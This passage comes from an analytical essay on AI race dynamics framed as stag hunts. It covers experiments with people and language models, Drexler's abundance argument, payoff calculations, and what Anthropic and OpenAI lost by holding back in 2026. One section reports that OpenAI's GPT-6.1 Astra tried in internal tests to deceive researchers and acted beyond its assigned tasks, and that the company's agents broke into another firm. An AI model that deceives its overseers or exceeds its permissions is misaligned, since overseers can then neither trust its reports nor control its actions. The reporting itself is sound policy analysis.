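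The directions of these effects are therefore more likely to carry over to AI races than the percentages in the tables, which shouldn't be read as forecasts. For example, a larger loss from lone restraint discourages people from choosing it even when q* is unchanged. People also frequently fail to reach the outcome they know is best for both of them, even with only pocket money at risk, and that failure is likewise more likely to carry over. For a race that happens only once, the first-round results are probably more relevant than the later ones, and they are more cooperative. But even if each of two players chooses stag 60 per cent of the time, both will do so in only 36 per cent of pairs.

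### People in a simulated AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) asked pairs of people recruited online to play companies in a technology race, and 340 people completed the experiment. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

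Unsafe choices also earned more in each round. At the end of the race, however, a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback rose in proportion to the winner's share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. A player who lost the race faced no such risk and kept its earnings from the rounds.

A single round isn't a stag hunt, because unsafe development earns more whatever the rival does. Two unsafe players even earn 2 points each, compared with 1 each for two safe players. The incentives change if each player has to choose one policy for the whole race. The expected payoffs for a race of nine rounds, the expected length, are as follows.

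| Maximum risk | R | T | P | S | Game between fixed policies | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 | Racing is better for both | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 | Stag hunt, q* = 0.68 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 | Stag hunt, q* = 0.03 | 56% |

If people had reasoned this way, those facing a 90 per cent risk should have chosen the safe option almost every time. They made as many unsafe choices as those facing 60 per cent, contrary to Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered prediction. One reason may be that players didn't have to commit to one policy for all nine rounds. Against a rival that is always safe, a single unsafe round is enough to win the whole prize, and even in the 90 per cent group it carries only a 10 per cent risk of a setback. Playing one unsafe round earns about 99 points on average, against 59 for staying safe throughout. Mutual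 safety therefore isn't stable in the game they played, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people choose between two stable outcomes.

The experiment is more informative about how people react to each other. The odds of a player making an unsafe choice were more than twice as high if the rival had made one in the previous round. Players' attitudes to risk, which the experimenters measured with a separate set of gambles, did not predict their choices.

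The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. In the fullest model, players who were ahead were less likely to choose unsafely if both players had chosen safely in the previous round, but the result only just reached statistical significance. In a simpler model, players who were ahead made slightly more unsafe choices. Fernández Domingos and Han state that these analyses were exploratory and don't establish cause and effect. The 10 per cent group is also hard to compare with the others because the researchers added it later and more than two thirds of its members were from South Africa, compared with less than a quarter of the 60 per cent group.

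### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* gave the same race to seven large language models. Over the first five rounds, people were unsafe 56 per cent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano was unsafe 17 per cent of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22 per cent and Claude Opus 5 33 per cent, and three of Google's Gemini models between 73 and 83 per cent. Only GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 per cent, was close to the human average.

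A model could match the human average and still play differently from people. The researchers sorted all the races into eleven common patterns of play. People showed all eleven, while nearly all of the two Claude models' races fell into two patterns, both of which began with mutual safety. The rival's last move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 would do, while the distance between the players best predicted what GPT-5-nano would do.

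Such choices probably do not always reflect an understanding of the game. The researchers tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the rules. It recalled them correctly 97 per cent of the time, but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 per cent of the time and the expected payoff 17 per cent of the time. Replacing the words "safe" and "unsafe" with arbitrary letters could also change how it played, depending on which letter stood for which action. A person who confused the two actions would fail the comprehension test and be excluded from the human experiment. The researchers did not give the seven main models this full test, so it is unclear whether those models understand the game better.

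Adding rivals had no consistent effect. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 33 per cent of the time when it was last and 20 per cent when it was leading. But when the prompt described its executive as very willing to take risks, it was unsafe 50 per cent of the time when last and 63 per cent when leading.

### Language models in stag hunts

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test, with 1,535 scenarios based on a catalogue of AI risks. Each scenario describes a realistic dilemma with the structure of a simple game, and 317 are stag hunts. Another language model, GPT-5.1, wrote the scenarios. Fifteen models then read each one from both sides and chose an action for each player.

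On average, a model chose stag for both players in 57 per cent of the stag hunts. It chose hare for both in 19 per cent, and in the remaining 24 per cent the choices didn't match or the answer was unusable. The share of joint stag choices ranged from 20 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast to 85 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3 8B. More capable models didn't consistently choose stag for both players more often. GPT-5.2 did so in 31 per cent of the games, less than half the rate of the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B. All of these models have since been superseded, so how widely the results varied matters more than how the models ranked.

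The experiments with people measured how often individuals chose stag, whereas these figures require two matching choices. Individually, the models chose stag about 69 per cent of the time. Pairing different models lowered the rate of matching choices by about 7 percentage points, and the rate fell most for the models that had chosen stag most often.

The models played differently when Cobben and colleagues removed the story around the payoffs and showed only a table of numbers. The rate at which both players chose stag rose from 70 to 90 per cent for Claude 4.5 Opus and fell from 84 to 22 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B. A model might therefore recommend restraint when an official describes the problem as a story about laboratories, but recommend the opposite when the same problem is in a spreadsheet.

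In these scenarios, unlike in an AI race, a player who takes the safe option does better if the other player does too. The instructions for writing them required P to be larger than T, so they aren't strict stag hunts. Cobben and colleagues call the safe equilibrium risk dominant, but they checked only the order of the payoffs, which doesn't determine q*. Their results therefore can't show how models respond to strategic risk, as the sixteen-game experiment does for people.

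The same researchers also tested five ways to improve the outcome, using six of the models and all the types of game. Telling a model that a trusted mediator recommended cooperating raised the rate of socially best outcomes by up to 31 percentage points. Telling it that the other side intended to cooperate helped overall but backfired in Chicken, where each player prefers to press on if the other gives way. Models often pressed on after this message, and the share of games that ended in a crash rose from 6 to 26 per cent. In a stag hunt, the same message gives a player a reason to cooperate.

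## Can greater shared abundance alone make mutual restraint the safer choice?

Advanced AI might make every country so rich that none has much reason to fight over its share. The engineer Eric Drexler made this argument in a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, and in a 2024 article with the same title. The name refers to the economist Vilfredo Pareto. A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, and Drexler calls a future Paretotopian if almost everyone would be better off in it than today.

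Drexler starts with two parties that each hold half of a fixed stock of resources, so one can gain only what the other loses. If the stock grows by half, both can gain, but if one party takes 90 per cent of the new total, the other ends up much worse off than before. If the stock grows a thousandfold, a party left with only 10 per cent still has 200 times what it started with.

Drexler also assumes that each doubling of a party's resources adds about the same amount to its wellbeing. A thousandfold expansion is about ten doublings, while moving from 50 to 90 per cent of the total is less than one. Trying to take 90 per cent could also start a conflict in which both sides lose the whole expansion. Drexler concludes that each side does best to aim for a division that the others consider reasonably fair.

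Ordinary growth is too slow for this reasoning to affect policy. At 3.5 per cent a year, Drexler's figure for the world economy, a thousandfold expansion takes about 200 years. AI would have to speed up growth enough for that expansion to happen within the period governments plan for.

The argument is mostly a comparison of the payoff from sharing the gains (R) with the payoff from trying to seize them (T), but the safer choice also depends on P and S.

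### Which payoffs does abundance raise?

The table shows four ways in which abundance could change the running example.

| Change | R | T | P | S | R − T | P − S | q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 5/7 (71%) |
| Multiply every payoff by ten | 100 | 80 | 50 | 0 | 20 | 50 | 5/7 (71%) |
| Add 10 whenever the rival restrains | 20 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 5/7 (71%) |
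| Add 10 only if both restrain | 20 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 12 | 5 | 5/17 (29%) |
| Add 10 to R and 11 to T | 20 | 19 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 5/6 (83%) |

Multiplying every payoff by ten increases the loss from restraining alone and the gain from matching a rival's restraint by the same factor, so a player needs to be just as confident as before that its rival will restrain. Adding 10 to a player's payoff whenever its rival restrains doesn't help either, because the player gets the 10 whether it restrains or races.

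Abundance makes restraint safer if the players get it only by restraining together. A joint research programme that would end as soon as either side began to race might have this effect. Abundance makes restraint harder if a lone racer can capture more of the new wealth than it would get by sharing. Adding 13 instead of 11 to T, the lone racer's payoff, would turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma.

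Drexler gives illustrative payoffs in *Coercive Cooperation* (2025). Two powers that cooperate get 95 each. If only one seeks domination, it gets 100 and the other gets −100. If both seek it, each gets "±100?", meaning that the result could be very good or very bad. The difference between 95 and 100 is small because both powers would be rich if they cooperated. But 100 is still more than 95, so a power certain of its rival's cooperation would seek domination.

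The risk of conflict can reverse this. If a lone bid for domination has more than a 2.5 per cent chance of failing and leaving both sides at −100, its expected payoff falls below the 95 from mutual cooperation. Cooperation is then the best reply to cooperation, but it isn't necessarily the safer choice. Suppose that the uncertain payoff averages 0 and that a lone bid fails 10 per cent of the time. Compared with bidding for domination, cooperating gains a power 15 if its rival also cooperates and loses it 100 if its rival doesn't, so it should cooperate only if it is at least 87 per cent sure that its rival will. Cooperation becomes risk dominant only when the chance of failure exceeds 52.5 per cent.

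### Delay and risk

Restraint may also delay abundance. Drexler doesn't calculate how much abundance would make up for the delay. The condition below extends the running example and is not a published result.

Let abundance be worth a to each player, whoever wins the race. If anyone races, abundance arrives early, but with probability p a catastrophe destroys it. If both players restrain, it arrives safely but late, and keeps only a share d of its value. The payoffs become:

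R = 10 + da

T = 8 + (1 − p)a

P = 5 + (1 − p)a

S = 0 + (1 − p)a

The two differences that determine q* are therefore:

R − T = 2 + (d − 1 + p)a

P − S = 5

More abundance makes restraint safer if the value lost to delay, 1 − d, is smaller than p, and favours racing if it is larger. Restraint becomes risk dominant only if (d − 1 + p)a is more than 3, the gap between the original 5 and 2. The table gives q* when the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent.

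| Share of value kept after delay | a = 10 | a = 30 | a = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 1 | 63% | 50% | 38% |
| d = 0.9 | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| d = 0.85 | 77% | 91% | None: racing is always better |

Even if delay does not reduce the value of abundance, that value, a, must exceed 30, three times the original payoff from mutual restraint, for restraint to be the safer choice. With d at 0.85, delay reduces the value by 15 per cent to avoid a 10 per cent risk, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma once a exceeds 40.

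A player that discounts the future by 3 per cent a year loses a tenth of the value of the gains after about three and a half years of delay, or after about one year at a rate of 10 per cent. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, points out that delay only postpones or forgoes gains, a finite loss, while the loss from a catastrophe could be unlimited. That is a good reason for society to wait, but the people who decide may be ill or close to leaving office, and may care much more about getting the gains soon.

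*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models both delay and risk. Three labs start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and work towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, this takes 18 months and has a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that limits research, it takes 69 months and the risk is 6 per cent. At Gan's discount rate of 0.25 per cent a month, the extra 51 months reduce the value by about 12 per cent. Several of the inputs come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan describes them as illustrative.

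A lab deciding whether to break the rule should consider only the risk it would add by itself. Gan's formulas imply that the risk would rise to about 39 per cent if one lab raced at full speed while the other two kept to the rule. Allowing for both delay and risk, the lab can expect to keep about 83 per cent of the value of shared abundance if it follows the rule and 61 per cent if it breaks it. More shared abundance therefore gives it a stronger reason to comply. In another of Gan's cases, a full-speed race has a 25 per cent risk. The lab then keeps about 89 per cent whether or not it complies, so greater abundance would hardly change its incentives.

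### If the winner gets more

So far, both players have received the same abundance even when only one of them wins. Gan instead divides the value of success into a part that every lab keeps and a prize that only one lab wins. Multiplying both parts by the same number doesn't change how fast the labs go, because their speed depends on the prize's share of the total. The risk of catastrophe is 49 per cent when the prize is a quarter of the total, 75 per cent when it is half and 81 per cent when it is three quarters. AI could therefore make every lab much richer without slowing the race, unless the part they all keep grew faster than the prize.

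In Tan's model, a larger prize can start a race to deploy. One side deploys AGI first and pays an investment cost I, while the other waits and gets a share f of the prize V. If π is the chance that the AGI is safe, each side prefers to go first when:

V > I / [π(1 − 2f)]

Suppose the investment costs 10 and the AGI has an even chance of being safe. If the follower gets nothing, each side wants to go first once the prize is worth more than 20. The threshold rises to 40 if the follower gets a quarter of the prize, and to 100 if it gets 40 per cent. If they split the prize equally, neither side wants to go first, however large the prize is.

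The size of the catastrophe doesn't appear in this condition, just as it dropped out of P − S in the LessWrong model. Tan concludes that a worse catastrophe doesn't deter either side. This holds only if someone will deploy anyway. Tan contrasts this with the model by Abraham and colleagues, in which countries choose before a race begins and the risk can still deter them.

### Diminishing returns

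An unequal division does less harm if extra resources matter less to a player that is already rich. To test this part of Drexler's argument, suppose each side starts with half of the world's resources and its payoff is the logarithm of the factor by which its resources grow. If both restrain, they divide the new total equally. A lone racer gets 90 per cent and its rival 10 per cent. If both race, each has an even chance of getting 90 per cent. Racing also risks wiping out the expansion, which would leave both sides with what they have today. Delay does not reduce either side's payoff.

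| Total resources after expansion | Mutual restraint stable if risk exceeds | Restraint risk dominant if risk exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times today's | 59% | 81% |
| 10 times | 20% | 42% |
| 1,000 times | 8% | 20% |
| 1,000,000 times | 4% | 11% |

These numbers support Drexler's argument. The advantage of having 90 per cent instead of half is the same in every row, while the amount that racing puts at risk keeps growing. If the players valued every unit of resources equally, the two boundaries would stay at about 44 and 62 per cent once the expansion was very large.

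However, the result depends on the loser's share. A loser that gets only 0.1 per cent of a thousandfold expansion is still twice as rich as today, but restraint then becomes risk dominant only at a risk above 37 per cent, instead of 20 per cent. Diminishing returns also don't remove the loss from delay. If delay takes away 15 per cent of the payoff from expansion, restraint can't be stable at a risk below 15 per cent, however large the expansion.

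Drexler acknowledges that the argument requires decision-makers to face the expansion as a single step. If resources grow tenfold three times and the players choose again each time, the 10-times row applies at every step, unless an early catastrophe would also make them lose the later gains. Drexler thinks that logarithmic utility may still overstate how greedy people are, because most would care more about doubling an income of $100,000 than about doubling one of $100 million.

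### Wanting to be ahead

Some people want to be richer or more powerful than their rivals, not just rich. Suppose a player subtracts a tenth of its rival's payoff from its own. The payoffs in the running example become 9, 8, 4.5 and −0.8, and q* rises from 71 to 84 per cent. If the player subtracts more than a fifth, racing is better even when the rival restrains.

Giving both sides the same extra amount in every outcome doesn't change which choice is safer. An extra 10 each for joint restraint does help. A player that subtracts a fifth of its rival's payoff from its own would then have a q* of 41 per cent. But a player that cares only about the difference between the two payoffs would attach no value to the extra 10, because its rival gets it too.

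Drexler thinks that abundance can satisfy some of the desire for status. His 2018 talk describes a future in which billionaires stay on top and build starships, while the poorest people have only orbital spacecraft. But he accepts that the desire for power over others remains a problem, and that the gap between 95 and 100 may be too small to account for "the joys of crushing an adversary". A government that wants to recover lost territory may refuse any amount of wealth as a substitute.

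### Promises to share the gains

Rivals could also agree in advance to divide whatever AI produces. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would commit to donating much of any extremely large profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds this commitment to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race.

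Each firm in the model chooses how safe to be, and being safer slows it down. The firms' "enmity" measures how bad they consider a rival's safe victory, from 0 if it is as good as their own to 1 if it is as bad as a disaster. When the firms know each other's capabilities, the winner's chance of avoiding disaster is its lead in capability divided by the enmity, capped at 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, that chance is 40 per cent.

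If the firms pledge half of the prize to causes they value at 80 per cent of their own profits, the effective enmity falls to about 0.28, because a firm gives up less by losing, and the chance of avoiding disaster rises to 72 per cent. The winner's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.65, even though it gives away half the prize, and the loser's rises from 0.20 to 0.47. The pledge also lowers the prize's value, but it does so in the same proportion for winners and losers, so this doesn't change how they behave.

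Bova and colleagues propose that the clause take effect only if every competitor signs, so that no firm gives up its profits while others keep theirs. They find that firms have more reason to join when the race is more dangerous, and that learning who is ahead rarely makes them want to leave.

In the running example, sharing can make restraint risk dominant without any extra abundance. If a lone racer had to give its rival a quarter of its payoff of 8, T would fall to 6, S would rise to 2 and q* would be 43 per cent. If the racer instead gave the 2 to a cause its rival didn't care about, S would stay at 0 and q* would be 56 per cent, so racing would still be safer.

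Many plans to share the gains from AI would benefit people other than the losing competitor. Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust* describes a proposed fund of the same name for AI profits, whose assets would belong to all of humanity and provide a basic income to the poorest people first. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* summarises Anthropic's proposals, which include wage insurance and expanded unemployment insurance for people whose jobs AI displaces. Such plans may be good policy, but they give a developer little reason to feel safer about losing the race.

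Labs could also share the technology itself. In Gan's model, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan notes that real releases are delayed and that foreign rivals can use them too.

A winner may also refuse to keep its promise. Bova and colleagues recognise that a company with such large profits might have the power to disrupt legal proceedings against it. Parties can also change the terms before any windfall arrives. In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the definition of AGI in their contract was unchanged. In April, they made OpenAI's revenue-share payments independent of its technological progress, which Willison (2026) took to be the end of their AGI clause. Rivals would probably find it harder than these partners did to trust each other's promises.

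A badly designed windfall clause could make the race worse. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the concern that managers who normally control a few per cent of profits might get to decide where half of the profits go. Winning would then be worth more to the people who set the company's pace. A trust that the managers didn't control could avoid this.

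### What Drexler could reply

In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler writes that radical abundance "addresses motivation; it doesn't address security". Drexler's full proposal also includes defensive weapons and verification that neither side is preparing to attack.

Drexler's case is stronger when it also includes uncertainty about who would win. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (2025) argues that no state can be confident of victory, because it can't know what its rival has developed or stolen, or how AI weapons would perform in a war. This uncertainty makes racing less attractive whatever the rival does. If it lowered T from 8 to 6 and P from 5 to 3 in the running example, q* would fall to 43 per cent and restraint would be risk dominant.

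The delay-and-risk condition may also overstate how much abundance is needed to make restraint risk dominant, because it assumes that a second racer adds no danger. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent with one racer and 19 per cent with two, and that delay does not reduce payoffs. Abundance then lowers P − S as well as raising R − T, so restraint becomes risk dominant when abundance is worth about 16, instead of 30.

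Delaying cooperation might also do less harm than it seems. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (2024), Drexler expects states to keep competing for now and switch to cooperation late, when the dangers are clearer and AI can help build defences quickly. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the danger of a full-speed race comes in roughly the last three months. If danger is concentrated near the end, a short pause at the right time could avoid much of it. But Tan expects a side that is behind to be most tempted to deploy an unsafe system when it sees its rival close to success. Drexler also warns that a state that expects to lose might take extreme measures, possibly including nuclear ones.

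A late switch therefore requires each side to believe that it will be secure even if the other doesn't follow. Drexler expects the productive capacity that creates abundance to help provide this security too, by building defensive systems on a scale that makes attack pointless. Such defences would raise S, but with Drexler's payoffs and a 10 per cent chance that a lone bid for domination fails, S would have to rise from −100 to above −15 before cooperation became the safer choice.

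## How much does it cost to hold back alone?

In the running example, a player that restrains while its rival races gets 0 instead of 5. No real developer or government knows its own payoffs. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed part of their frontier work with no guarantee that the other would do the same, and the results give some idea of how large the loss might be.

The quantity to estimate is P − S, the amount a developer loses by holding back while its rival races. It excludes the losses from a pause by every developer. Such a pause may make patients wait longer for new medicines and investors wait longer for returns, but those losses lower R without changing P or S. P − S also differs from the temptation to race alone, T − R, which assumes that the rival holds back. A developer with no wish to exploit its rival's restraint could still lose heavily by being the only one to slow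 down.

It is easy to mistake evidence about one of these for evidence about another. In September 2026, Amodei called for a slower frontier, leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day, and AI stocks fell. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Connor Martin calls this reaction a strong incentive against slowing down, because Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars. But investors had just heard the whole industry talk about slowing down together, so the fall in prices is mostly evidence about R − P. Estimating P − S from share prices would require comparing the shares of a company that slowed down with those of rivals that carried on. That became possible for Anthropic in November, when, as Lotz notes, it went public less than two weeks before disclosing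 its training delay.

### What a lone restrainer loses

| Loss | How one could measure it |
|---|---|
| Lead time | Days by which restraint delays the developer's next capability milestone, compared with the usual gap between rivals |
| Revenue | Sales that go to rivals while a product is late, minus whatever the developer earns from the computing power it frees |
| Finance and staff | The fall in its share price relative to its rivals', and the change in resignations and refused job offers |
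| Influence over rules | How often rivals and governments adopt its practices, before and after it falls behind |
| Security (states only) | The added chance that a rival attacks or coerces it while the rival is ahead |

Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, but he doesn't quantify the loss in the essay's opening account of this record. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the company sometimes does the right thing to its near-term disadvantage and sometimes doesn't.

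Delaying a product may also cost less than it seems to. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September 2026 because its Astra model was using so much computing power. A company in that position has more customers than it can serve. If it can use some of its training hardware to serve them, it recovers part of the revenue lost by delaying its next model.

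Restraint can take staff away from frontier work without driving them out of the company. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that push its models forward to other projects, including alignment. Restraint may also help with recruitment. Amodei says many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that rivals became interested in the practice after a few candidates told them so. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates say this to fit in at Anthropic. If Amodei is even partly right, though, holding back alone could attract some of the people it was expected to drive away.

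Amodei similarly says that a company has more influence on others' standards when it leads, but can still influence them from behind. Dropping from first place to a close second would therefore lose it some influence, though probably not much.

Developers may also count as a loss the harm they expect if somebody less careful wins. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on LessWrong, illustrates this with an 80 per cent chance that AI goes well if your own company builds it quickly, and 60 per cent if another company does. If joining the race gives you an even chance of winning, it raises the chance of a good outcome from 60 to 70 per cent, and stopping alone gives up those 10 points. I expect most developers to see themselves as the careful one, and they can't all be right, so their own estimates of this part of P − S are likely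 to be too high.

### Six weeks or three days?

Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. In the passage StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

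The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ran the same decision through its model of AI progress and got a much smaller delay in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over another company, while three days is about 3 per cent of it.

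The two figures differ so much because Anthropic delayed one training run but continued its research. Stopping all research for six weeks would set it back about six weeks. During the delay, its staff can keep finding better methods with their existing models, then use those methods to train the new one. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) calls this build-up of unused improvements an algorithmic overhang. The loss is the extra help that the new model would have given researchers in the meantime. If that help would have made research 5 to 7 per cent faster, going without it for 42 days loses two to three days of progress. This rough check is not how the AI Futures Project's model works, but it shows that the model's result is plausible.

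Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on better models. Although shorter than six weeks, this wait could set the company back more because it applies again to every such model. Lifland gives estimates for two milestones, the full automation of AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Restraint | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
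|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

During takeoff, AI does more and more of the research that improves it. A waiting period before each new model is used slows that research, and the delays add up. Gould and Bostock (2026) explain in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that the total is months rather than years because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Using the same model of takeoff, they find that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days.

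Holding back affects revenue and the race to automate research differently. Customers compare the products they can buy today, so revenue depends on when a model is released, and a model that starts training six weeks late may well reach them six weeks late. The research race depends on capability, and a developer may lose only a few days there. Amodei and Lifland can therefore both be right about the same decision.

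All the capability figures depend on how takeoff goes. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) changes one main assumption in the AI Futures Project's approach, so that AI improves more slowly at research whose value is hard to measure. This moves the projected arrival of AI that outperforms top experts from mid-2027 to February 2029. With another year and a half for rivals to overtake each other, a lead of a few days at the start would matter even less.

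How much Anthropic loses by holding back also depends on what it would have done otherwise. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post asks whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, it lost almost nothing by delaying. Someone replies that faking a delay would be risky because an employee could expose it.

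Both sources of these numbers have a stake in how large the delay appears. Amodei runs a newly listed company and is asking for laws that would bind its rivals, so a delay that sounds like a real sacrifice helps his case, although shareholders might prefer to hear that the sacrifice was small. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, and a small estimate supports the view that voluntary steps fall short. But he also says the model probably understates the delay, and he credits the 14-day wait with a larger effect than the six-week one, which someone who only wanted to belittle Anthropic would be unlikely to do.

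### The case of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI has held back in more ways. When it paused frontier training in August 2026, it also moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The break-in at Hugging Face was one reason for the pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives another, which is early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might cross the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability.

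OpenAI still had products despite the pause. It launched GPT-6 Astra in September and two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, later that month. It then cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had expected to be much better at handling tasks without human help. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* that, in internal tests, the model had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond the tasks they gave it.

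Later events suggest that cancelling a release is very different from abandoning a line of work. OpenAI planned to keep using the same base model for research, according to Davis's (2026) short summary of the Wall Street Journal's report. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in the same week as the cancellation, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage that trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI released its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*), less than two months after the cancelled launch.

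The cost of restraint was less than what OpenAI might have earned from GPT-6.1 Astra in those weeks. Releasing it would have meant selling a model that lied to its users and exceeded its permissions, a few months after the company's agents had broken into another firm. Some customers would have left, and another incident could have cost far more than a missed launch. For a defective model, P − S may even be negative, in which case a company should hold it back whatever its rivals do.

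OpenAI says in *People must remain in control of the future*, a 30 November post proposing shared rules for all developers, that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models hurt its competitive position. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of the post, reports the company's argument that a lab holding back alone can lose ground. This is plausible, but a company that wanted rules to bind its competitors too would say the same. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had already signed a petition saying that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any one lab from slowing alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The petition shows that many people in the industry believe P − S is large, but it doesn't establish how large P − S is.

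It is also hard to treat either company as holding back alone, because OpenAI had paused some of its training and cancelled a model in the months before Anthropic's delay. Not all of Anthropic's rivals were racing at full speed, and a six-week delay might have hurt Anthropic more if they had been.

### The lead between the United States and China

A state estimating what it would lose by holding back alone starts with how far ahead or behind it is. Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Lifland says only that the American lead is nowhere near "many years". People disagree about whether the lead is growing. Axios reported fears that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were closing the gap, while one of StanislavKrym's readers thinks China has begun to fall behind because American companies have made it harder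 to train on their models' outputs.

Amodei has reasons to favor both ends of his range. A narrow lead supports the essay's call to keep restricting exports to China, and a wide one supports its call to slow down.

A country in the lead can pause alone and stay ahead if the pause is shorter than its lead. If the United States is nine months ahead and halts for three, it is still about six months ahead, and its main loss is the added risk that it has misjudged the gap. A year-long halt would put it behind. P − S therefore rises slowly at first, then steeply as the pause approaches the length of the lead.

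This helps explain a disagreement about how long America can slow down alone. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that America's lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the lead, and so probably requires a deal with China. A few months of caution might do little harm to America's position, but a pause long enough to satisfy Lifland would be ruinous to attempt alone. Lifland would still have the United States pause first, to gain time and show China that it is serious. If China then seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing.

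It is harder to say how much a state would lose by coming second. The case for a small loss is that a lead of a few months gives no decisive advantage. To defeat a rival, a state has to use its better model to build weapons, defences and factories, and if that takes longer than the lead lasts, the rival will have a similar model before the work is done. The rival can also shorten the gap by copying or theft, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect that if an American company trained an AI able to replace its human researchers in the near future, China could probably steal the recipe for training it, and perhaps the model itself.

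The weak point in this argument is that it measures the lead in months. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI already speeds up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. At that pace, nine months bring as much progress as about 15 months did before. They also estimate a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. If they are right, a state nine months ahead might have millions of expert-level AI workers and engineers while its rival had none, which would also let it build weapons faster. In ronbodkin's slower scenario, a nine-month lead would be a much smaller advantage.

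RAND has not committed to either view. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes a RAND paper on how the United States should secure its advantage on the way to superintelligence. The paper mainly advises spending money now to keep options open, because so much about the next phase is unknown. Clark has a stake in the subject as a co-founder of Anthropic, but the advice fits the evidence, since nobody has shown what a lead of 6 to 12 months would let a state do.

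### A worked estimate

Suppose two American developers are evenly matched, restraint means keeping up the 14-day wait throughout takeoff, and finishing first instead of second is worth 100 points. Only the delay and the gap between companies have a published basis. The other inputs below are guesses, chosen to show how the calculation works.

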